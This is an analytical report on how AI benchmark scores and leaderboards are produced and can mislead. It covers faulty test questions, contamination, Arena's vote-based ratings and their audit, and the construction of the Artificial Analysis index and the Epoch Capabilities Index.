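If a test contains faulty questions, as MMLU does, the highest score a model can legitimately reach is below 100%. When scores level off near that limit, the plateau looks just like a slowdown in progress.

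FrontierMath had far more faulty questions than its makers expected. 量子位 reports that OpenAI noticed errors while testing its models, and that Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. The final version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

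A broken question can mislead. In an earlier case, Epoch AI corrected a misprint in one of its public problems and realised that several models had been giving the right answer to the question as printed.

If no model could earn credit on the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, the highest possible score on the original test was 62%. A model that improved from 90% to 99% on the sound problems would have raised its overall score from 56% to 61%. The record of 48% would mean solving 77% of the sound problems, which is at least consistent with GPT-5.5's 75% on the corrected set.

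Allowing for this ceiling raises the gain from July 2025 to May 2026 from 2.9 logits to 3.7, and lowers the gain from May to September from 3.8 to 2.5. The apparent speed-up in the monthly rate of gain shrinks from more than threefold to about 1.7 times. If Astra had missed three of the 41 problems instead of one, there would be no speed-up. The assumption that every faulty problem was impossible is probably too strong, but the calculation shows that these three scores are weak evidence about acceleration.

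SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves one when its fix passes automatic checks. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those problems and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the problems where faults were most likely.

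OpenAI also examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are faulty. On the same assumption, the ceiling there would be about 70%. OpenAI has an interest in how people judge these tests, since its models compete on them. But it is hard to dispute that faulty tasks lower scores, so a flat trend on either benchmark is weak evidence that coding ability has stalled.

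### Contamination

Contamination has the opposite effect. If a model has memorised the answers to a fraction c of the questions and would otherwise solve a fraction p of any set, its expected score is:

observed score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model that would score 40% without having seen a test scores 52% if it has memorised a fifth of the answers. Later models are more likely to have seen the test, because its questions have had longer to spread online. Memorisation then raises later scores more than earlier ones, which looks like faster progress. If every model in a trend had the same advantage, their order would be unchanged and the trend would be only somewhat distorted. Replacing the test with a fresh one removes the advantage, and the resulting drop in scores can look like a setback.

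Faulty questions and contamination can also hide each other's effects on a score. When a test rejects correct fixes and accepts only those close to the original programmer's, a model that has seen the original may pass where a more capable one fails. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A score higher than a model could reach without having seen the solutions therefore suggests contamination, but a score just below that limit may still combine too little credit for some answers with too much for others.

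One way to detect contamination is to compare a model's scores on problems its developer could have seen with its scores on problems the developer couldn't have seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the withheld ones. Contamination would normally produce the reverse. The difference isn't statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro showed a similar pattern, solving five of the 28 and ten of the 20, so the withheld problems may be easier. If they are, the comparison could miss slight contamination.

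Using questions that nobody has answered is a stronger safeguard. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. No solution was available to memorise when the problems were chosen, but the test is so hard that Astra solved only two and the other four systems solved none. On a test this hard, a model could improve a great deal and still score zero.

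## How leaderboard positions are produced

Arena's ratings come from users' votes and the Artificial Analysis index comes from benchmark scores, so the two leaderboards can mislead in different ways.

### From votes to ratings

Anyone can type a prompt into Arena. Two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena ranks the models using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate sports teams and video game players. This method takes the strength of each opponent into account, whereas ranking by share of wins would favor models that mostly met weak opponents.

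Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, set out the method as part of a critical audit of Arena. Each AI model i has a strength πᵢ, and its chance of beating model j is:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The calculation finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes at once. Two models can be compared even if they have never met, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. Ratings are the same strengths on a logarithmic scale. If d is the gap between two ratings, the formula becomes:

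P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model. Adding 100 points to every rating would change none of the predictions, so a rating of 1500 means nothing without another rating to compare it with. A tie usually counts as half a win for each model.

The ratings that IT之家 published on 30 November 2026 give these predictions:

| Board and places | Ratings | Gap | Expected wins for the higher-rated model |
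|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 1st against 2nd | 1527 and 1520 | 7 | 51% |
| Text, 1st against 9th | 1527 and 1502 | 25 | 54% |
| Text, 1st against 30th | 1527 and 1482 | 45 | 56% |
| Web development, 1st against 30th | 1822 and 1637 | 185 | 74% |

On the text board, users would prefer the ninth-ranked model to the first-ranked about 46 times in 100. The web development board separates its models much more clearly.

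Ratings also have a margin of error that depends mainly on the number of votes. For a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% margin is about ±680 ÷ √n. Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, had 4,255 votes, which gives ±10.4, and its published margin is ±10. Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,109 votes and a published margin of ±3, slightly wider than the formula gives. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes, and a margin of ±1 would take about 460,000.

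If the errors in two ratings are independent, the margin on the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Carbon leads second-placed Gemini 4 Argon by 7 ±11, which is a tie. It leads third-placed Gemini 4 Neon by 15 ±13, which is just large enough to count as a real difference, even though the two models' own margins overlap. Treating all ratings with overlapping margins as ties is therefore a little too cautious.

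### When the votes stand still

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June. Fable 5 scores about seven points higher than Opus 4.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not much less than the nine-point gap between o1 and GPT-5. On Arena's text board, Fable 5 leads Opus 4.6 by one point, 1504 ±4 to 1503 ±3. Opus 4.7, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 are also within two points of Opus 4.6. Someone who judged Anthropic by this board alone would conclude that it had made no progress since February.

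One likely reason for the newer model's small lead, as for Fable 5.2's low rank on the same board, is that most prompts are everyday questions. Suppose only 5% of prompts are hard, and users prefer the newer model's answer on 80% of those and on half of the rest. The newer model would then win 51.5% of the votes, a lead of only about ten rating points.

There is some indirect evidence that harder tasks produce wider gaps between models. GDPval-AA, a test of office work, also rates models by comparing pairs of outputs. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 on it by 1818 to 1638. If the usual formula applies, Fable 5 would win 74% of those comparisons. Its lead over Opus 4.8 on Arena's text board is 22 points, which implies a win rate of 53%. The office tasks are harder, but GDPval-AA also uses AI models as judges where Arena uses its users, and the effort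 settings may differ, so task difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

The votes for the two models may also come from different periods. The vote total for Claude Opus 5.5 rose by almost 700 between the boards that IT之家 (2026) published on 23 November and those of the following week. The totals for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 fell slightly, presumably because Arena removed some votes. Neither model seems to have been receiving many new votes, so Opus 4.6's rating may be based largely on prompts and opponents from last spring. This could have distorted the one-point gap in either direction.

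The safety filters that send some of Fable 5's requests to Opus 4.8 probably matter less. If they redirected 8% of prompts, as they did in Artificial Analysis's tests, they would lower Fable 5's Arena rating by only about two points.

Another possible explanation is that votes reward a convincing style more than a correct answer. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, conclude that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical queries. Their main evidence is the audit by Singh and colleagues, which found that developers could improve their ratings in ways that had little to do with making better models. The audit didn't test whether votes reward persuasiveness.

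### The best of ten tries

Singh and colleagues analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the team began the study after suspecting that Arena was showing a Cohere model to users too rarely. They therefore have an interest in the result, but much of their data is public.

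"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the one they preferred. In early 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's board for image understanding. The counts are probably too low, because they come from a sample of battles over three months.

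Picking the best of several measured ratings inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If the errors are normally distributed, a single rating has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that ten ratings all fall below that level is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so the best of ten exceeds it about half the time. On average, the best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the best of two and about 2.0 for the best of 27.

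Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to the live leaderboard. One was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. With margins of about ±21 points, each rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points above their average by luck alone.

Real candidates for release also differ in quality. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both finalists in the company's internal tests, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap barely exceeds its margin of error of about 34 points, so it is weak evidence of how much versions usually differ.

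The paper gives conflicting figures for its simulation of the effect. The summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. The first would require the versions' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. The smaller gain seems more plausible given the live test, though a single pair of versions is too little evidence to confirm it. Even a 50-point gain would lift a model from 30th place to first on the text board of November 2026.

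However, some of that gain reflects a real difference in what users prefer, because a developer that tests ten versions can release the one users like best. The part that comes from luck shrinks as votes accumulate after the launch. A lucky excess of 17 points in a model's first 1,000 votes adds less than two points to its score once the model has 10,000. The advantage is still unfair if only some developers can test this way. The score is also misleading if customers get a different version from the one on the leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that they would get the same one.

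"The Leaderboard Illusion" called for Arena to publish every private result permanently and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three per developer at a time. Its findings describe the leaderboard in early 2025 and are not evidence that a particular rating from November 2026 is inflated. IT之家 reports that a new model must now collect a certain number of votes before it enters the rankings. This limits the noise in new ratings but doesn't stop a developer from choosing among private results.

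### Who gets the votes

Arena's users supply developers with data as well as ratings. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to it, while developers whose models run on somebody else's servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) combined. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

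Arena data can help a developer prepare for future votes because some prompts recur. Cohere received prompts from Arena in December 2024, and 7.3% of them appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on data that differed only in how much came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

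| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. This corresponds to about 200 rating points, though it was measured on a test set with an AI judge rather than on the live board. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, and the researchers took this as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena.

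The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Training on answering users' questions could make a model more helpful in conversation without improving its multiple-choice scores. A better test would have used chat prompts from a different website. The experiment does show that Arena data can help a lot on Arena-like prompts, at least for a small model that hasn't had much of it. A large developer with years of its own chat data would probably gain less.

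Arena also has to decide when to stop showing older models to users. Its rules at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if newer models in the same series had replaced it, or if enough others were better and no more expensive. The audit found that 205 of the 243 models were receiving almost no new votes, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

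Retiring a model can also affect the ratings of models that stay. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the conditions of comparison stay the same, but the mix of prompts on Arena changes. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models while the mix of tasks gradually shifted. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the ranking of the four. They chose the models' strengths to show that this could happen, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how often it does.

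### What goes into the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis avoids most of these problems by running the same tests on every model. It has to decide instead which tests to use and how much each one counts. Artificial Analysis gives the weights for version 5 as follows:

| Category (25% each) | Benchmark | Weight | Tasks or questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | 91 |
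| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 657 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 132 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | 66 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 70 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | 3,000 |
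| General | HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 10% | 1,000 |

A benchmark's weight in the index has little to do with how many questions it has. Three benchmarks with a total of 293 tasks make up 45% of the index, while AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions, makes up 15%. Solving seven more of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science adds 1.5 points to a model's total, which is more than the one-point gap between first and second place when version 5 came out.

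Even this index has a component that resembles a vote board, AA-Briefcase. AI judges compare pairs of submissions, and the results are combined with a checklist of requirements to produce a rating. Artificial Analysis converts the rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1800 counts as 65%. It freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so that models added later don't change the totals of older ones.

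The weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and different weights could produce a different leader. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), no model led on every test when version 5 came out. Claude Opus 5.5 led on three tests, including FrontierCode 2.0, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on both science tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, although it was well behind on the overall index.

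### How the index keeps changing

Artificial Analysis has changed the index often, mainly because models outgrow the tests. When it introduced version 4.0 in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported. The changes have since become more frequent:

| Version | Date | Main changes | Private or held-out share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Harder versions of three tests, more weight on multi-step tasks | 20% |
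| 4.2 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf added, GPQA Diamond dropped | 40% |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0 added | 45% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Two new tests, three upgraded, three dropped | 60% |

The weights have changed along with the tests. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in June, at 20%. It counted for 10% in September and is no longer part of the index.

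Frequent changes to an index make it hard to follow progress, but an index that never changed would soon become saturated. When it announced version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep its index stable through several major launches. It went ahead in September because the frontier was moving so quickly.

### Kimi's nine-point fall

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October and reported that the gap between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and 46 on version 5, which Opus 5.5 led with 58. The old gap of 3 points implies that the leader on version 4.3.2 also scored 58, so the whole change came from Kimi's lower score. Kimi had not become worse, and the wider gap is not evidence about the pace of open-weight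 models.

Kimi was also not yet an open-weight model. Artificial Analysis marked Kimi's weights as "not yet released", and its earlier page had classed the model as proprietary. IT之家 reported that Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November. The highest-scoring models with weights already available were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which both scored 32. The gap on 27 October was therefore 12 points if Kimi counts as open-weight because of the promised release, and 26 if it doesn't.

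The gap didn't stay at 12 for long. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 28 October that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place, which would have widened it again.

IT之家 interprets the wider gap as a sign that the switch to private questions removed score inflation caused by training on public ones. This may be part of the explanation, but the evidence is weak. Two of Kimi's largest shortfalls were on HLE-Diamond, where it scored 37% against 68% for Opus 5.5, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 34% against 63% for Astra. Neither test seems to be private or held-out, since the other tests that Artificial Analysis describes that way already make up the full 60%. Terminal-Bench-Science alone accounts for more than four of the 11 points between Kimi and Astra.

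Version 5 also widened gaps between effort settings of the same model, which contamination can't explain because the settings share the same training data. The gap between the lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and doubled to 20 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. At least part of Kimi's fall therefore probably reflects harder tests that separate strong models from weaker ones more clearly. To isolate contamination, Artificial Analysis would need to compare public and private questions of equal difficulty on the same test.

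### What a rank leaves out

News reports often give only a model's rank, which doesn't show how far apart the models' scores are. On Arena's board for agents, the first model leads the second by 8.3 percentage points, and the second leads the third by 0.8.

A model's rank can also change when its score doesn't. Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to eighth on the text board in the week to 22 November because two new models entered above it. The following week, still rated 1503, it rose to seventh because Fable 5.2 lost one point. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained one point that week and rose two places.

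The number of places between two models also depends on how many other models the board lists. Some boards list the same model more than once at different effort settings, so Opus 5.5 was both second and eighth on the agents board. A developer could push a rival down the list by releasing several similar models, without improving on its own best result.

For measuring progress, a model's score and its margin of error are much more informative than its rank. A fall from first place to fifth could mean that a developer has stalled, or that four others have just overtaken it by a point each. A rank is still useful to a buyer who wants a short list of models to try.

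### Joining one version to the next

Scores are better than ranks only as long as the test stays the same. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score on the Artificial Analysis index had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, even though the best models had clearly improved. Subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't make old and new scores comparable, because a new version of the test affects some models much more than others. Datamager calculated that one version change lowered scores by 30% on average and by up to half for some models.

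The most direct remedy is to score the old models again on the new version. Artificial Analysis does this for small updates. In August it moved all its published results to version 4.1.1, and most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's rose by 2.7 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Changing the grader is relatively cheap because the existing answers can be graded again, but a new test requires running every model again, and Opus 5.5 at its highest setting costs about $10 per task. Developers also withdraw old models, after which nobody outside the company can run them. Models from several years ago may score close to zero on a test designed for current ones.

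Where a full rerun isn't practical, an analyst can chain the versions together using models that have scores on both. Suppose three models scored 40, 50 and 60 on the old version and 20, 28 and 36 on the new one. The two sets of scores fit a straight line:

new score = 0.8 × old score − 12

A later model that scores 44 on the new version would then have scored about 70 on the old one. Each further change of version needs a new link, which adds more error. If each link has an independent error of two points, three links have a combined error of about 3.5 points.

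Chaining works only if the two versions measure roughly the same ability. In the move to version 5, if the leader stayed at 58 while Kimi went from 55 to 46, a line through those two models would absurdly give a score of zero on version 5 to any model that had scored 43.5 before. An analyst needs many linking models spread across the whole range of scores, and should check whether leaving one out changes the result much.

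Datamager's version of this remedy keeps the older models' scores permanently fixed and estimates each new test's difficulty from how those models do on it, so a harder test doesn't make models look worse. With OpenAI's o1 fixed at 1200, GPT-5 scores 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1900. On this scale the frontier rose by more than 300 points over a year in which the published top score fell by eight. The frontier surely did rise, but the exact figures come from a personal blog whose code wasn't public. Because the old scores are fixed, early mistakes are never corrected.

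Artificial Analysis now uses separate indexes to track progress over time and to compare current models. Alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index, it launched a Progress Index, which puts the main language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale. IT之家 reports that the Progress Index's design draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Intelligence Index remains the company's main measure for comparing the best current models, and it can keep changing as they improve.

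## Putting models tested on different benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number, even though hardly any two models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Because it links many benchmarks, it can also track progress for longer than any one of them stays useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) set out the original method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employed two of its five authors. Epoch AI has since changed the calculation but kept the basic idea.

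### A mostly empty table

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark, and a score wherever someone has run that model on that benchmark. Most of the cells are empty. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the table. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of these benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, most of which are old tests such as MMLU and GSM8K.

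Epoch AI first corrects the scores for guessing and for faulty questions:

adjusted score = (score − score from guessing) ÷ (highest possible score − score from guessing)

Scores on different benchmarks can be rescaled so that 0% is the score expected from guessing and 100% is the score for solving every valid problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 28% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing earns 25%, then becomes 4%. The record of 48% on the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4 becomes 80%, because Epoch AI treats 40% of the problems in that version as faulty.

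If a model has scores at several effort settings, Epoch AI uses the best one on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what the model can do. But the best of several noisy scores is partly luck, as with the private versions on Arena, and a recent model with six settings gets more chances at a lucky score than GPT-4 did. The index may therefore favor recent models slightly.

### What the formula estimates

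The index predicts each score with the logistic curve, written σ here for short:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

As before, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability needed to score 50%) and α is the benchmark's slope. Each model has the same C on every benchmark. Epoch AI can't observe any of these values directly, so it estimates them all from the scores.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

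| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near 145 on the index, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

### Linking two models that share no test

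Suppose three models have taken two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | – |
| Y | 88% | 12% |
| Z | – | 50% |

The scale needs a starting point, so let X have a capability of 0. The rest follows in four steps:

1. X scores 50% on the easy test, so that test's difficulty is also 0.
2. Y scores 88% on it. The logit of 88% is about 2, so Y's capability is 2.
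3. Y scores 12% on the hard test. The logit of 12% is about −2, so the hard test is 2 units above Y, at 4.
4. Z scores 50% on the hard test, so Z's capability is 4.

Z comes out about 4 units above X, although they have no test in common. The result also implies that X should score about 2% on the hard test and Z about 98% on the easy one, which someone could check by running those tests.

Z's estimated capability depends on Y's score on the easy test. Suppose Y had memorised some of that test's answers and would otherwise have scored 73%, a logit of 1. Y's capability would then be 1, the hard test's difficulty 3 and Z's capability 3. Y's contamination would have raised Z's estimated capability by one unit, even if Z's own result was uncontaminated.

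The example also assumes that the slopes are known. If the easy test's slope were 0.5, Y would be 4 units above X instead of 2, and Z would be 6 above X. Estimating the slopes requires scores from many models that have taken overlapping sets of tests, because a single linking model isn't enough.

### Fitting all the scores at once

The real table has many such links, and they don't agree exactly, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. They used least squares, which looks for the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, and added a small penalty for extreme values.

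Epoch AI has used a Bayesian method since 4 November 2026, according to *Alexander Barry*, its list of publications by the head of its capabilities tracking team. The method draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the scores, rather than finding one best set. A model's published ECI is its average over these sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If one model is ahead of another in 85% of the sets, there is an 85% chance that it is more capable, assuming the formula is right.

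The method lets each benchmark have its own noise level, which shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. For a benchmark with typical noise, the standard deviation might be 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and about 3 points at 98%. But the curve is so flat near the top that, with a slope of 0.1, the smaller error corresponds to roughly 14 index points of capability, compared with 4 in the middle. Near-perfect scores therefore have little influence on a model's ECI. Epoch AI also treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, so a perfect score doesn't imply infinite capability.

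Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original paper's scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 index points. GPT-4's score of 1.60 converts to 125.0, close to the 125.7 in Epoch AI's later data.

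| | 2025 paper | Current index |
|---|---|---|
| Models included | At least four benchmark scores | At least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% |
| Fit | Least squares | Bayesian |
| Fixed points | The WinoGrande benchmark: difficulty 0, slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 |
| Uncertainty | How far a value can move before the fit gets 5% worse | 90% credible interval |

The two anchor models have no credible interval because the index measures every other model relative to them, though their exact capability is also uncertain. An index point is a twentieth of the estimated gap between Sonnet and GPT-5. If that gap were really 10% larger than estimated, a model at 170 should be at about 166. Such an error would stretch or shrink the whole scale evenly, so it would change the points gained per year but not the ratio between one period's pace and another's.

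The intervals are wide enough to make gains over short periods uncertain. In early September, before the change of method, Epoch AI put OpenAI's o1 at 142.7, with an interval of 140.9 to 143.7, and its o3 at 147.1, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5. The gain over the four months between them was 4.4 points, but comparing opposite ends of the intervals gives anything from 1.6 to 7.6. That range is crude and probably too wide, but it shows how little can be learned about pace from two consecutive models.

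### Why old scores change

Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, new data about one model can change the ECI of another. Suppose a fourth model, W, takes both tests in the example above and scores 90% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Y's results put the hard test 4 units above the easy one, but W's put it only 3.2 above. Averaging the two gives about 3.6, so Z falls from 4 to 3.6.

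A new benchmark can have the same effect if it links models that previously had few tests in common. Epoch AI says that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data haven't changed, and that it may revisit the anchors. An analyst should therefore take all the scores in a trend from one edition of the index and give that edition's date.

Recent scores are probably the least settled. Ho and colleagues thought they had somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them. When nearly every score is close to zero, it is hard to tell a very difficult test from a slightly less difficult one. The ECI scores of the strongest new models depend heavily on these tests, so an apparent speed-up over the last few months could grow or disappear as more results arrive.

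How questions are grouped into benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's overall score, not the answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 enter the index as separate benchmarks. Separating them is reasonable because they differ greatly in difficulty, but a different division would have given mathematics a different weight.

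### How well one number predicts scores

Ho and colleagues compared the scores their formula predicted with the scores models got. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The estimates used these same scores, so the percentages measure how well the formula fits existing results, not how well it forecasts new ones.

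They also compared the capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both FrontierMath and time horizon results.

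This was better evidence that the index measures something beyond its own tests. It would be harder to repeat today, because METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 inputs to the index.

The remaining weaknesses mostly come from the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks cover only part of economically useful work. Developers can also train for particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far behind those models are.

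### One capability or several

The stitching example works only if Y's scores on both tests reflect the same ability. If the easy test measured coding and the hard one mathematics, and Y was poor at mathematics, the calculation would overestimate the hard test's difficulty and therefore Z's capability.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. Part of this correlation is due to the passage of time. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a table that covers several years will show high correlations even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths.

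Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component accounted for about half of it and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it resembled general capability. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were better at working with software and tools, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general level would suggest. The five highest were all Claude models. The analysis filled in the many missing scores using the five most similar models, which could have made the models look more alike than they are.

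Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in both cases. The difference matters for forecasts because in the contingent world, general progress continues only while developers keep investing in each area. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world.

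Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the 96 combinations of model and effort setting that had scores on all 12 selected benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and about half of the differences between models on that factor were associated with release date. After Zhu removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points but was still more than half. Newer models being better at everything therefore explains only part of the general factor.

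Zhu then predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks of paid or practical work from their scores on the other 11. With linear methods, which fitted best, three factors predicted these scores slightly better than one. The average squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where the variance of the scores is 1. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better with these methods. With methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted the four work benchmarks better. On balance, this suggests that one number captures most of what the benchmarks have in common but loses some real information. The 96 rows include several settings of the same models, so there are fewer than 96 independent cases.

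The case against a single scale is much stronger when people are included. Most people can solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The formula predicts that whichever has the higher C, the person or the model, will do better on both tests, so no choice of C values can match both results.

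One solution is to give each test-taker several abilities and each benchmark a weight for each of them:

expected score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − d)

An extension of the index from the summer of 2026 included people as test-takers and measured four abilities separately: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It placed the best models above every human group in scientific knowledge but below human experts in abstract reasoning. But only 6% of the table had scores, and repeated fits produced different abilities until its builders added assumptions. One was that each new release in a model family tends to be better than the last. This is reasonable for describing what models are good at, but it makes the result less suitable for measuring pace because it builds in some progress.

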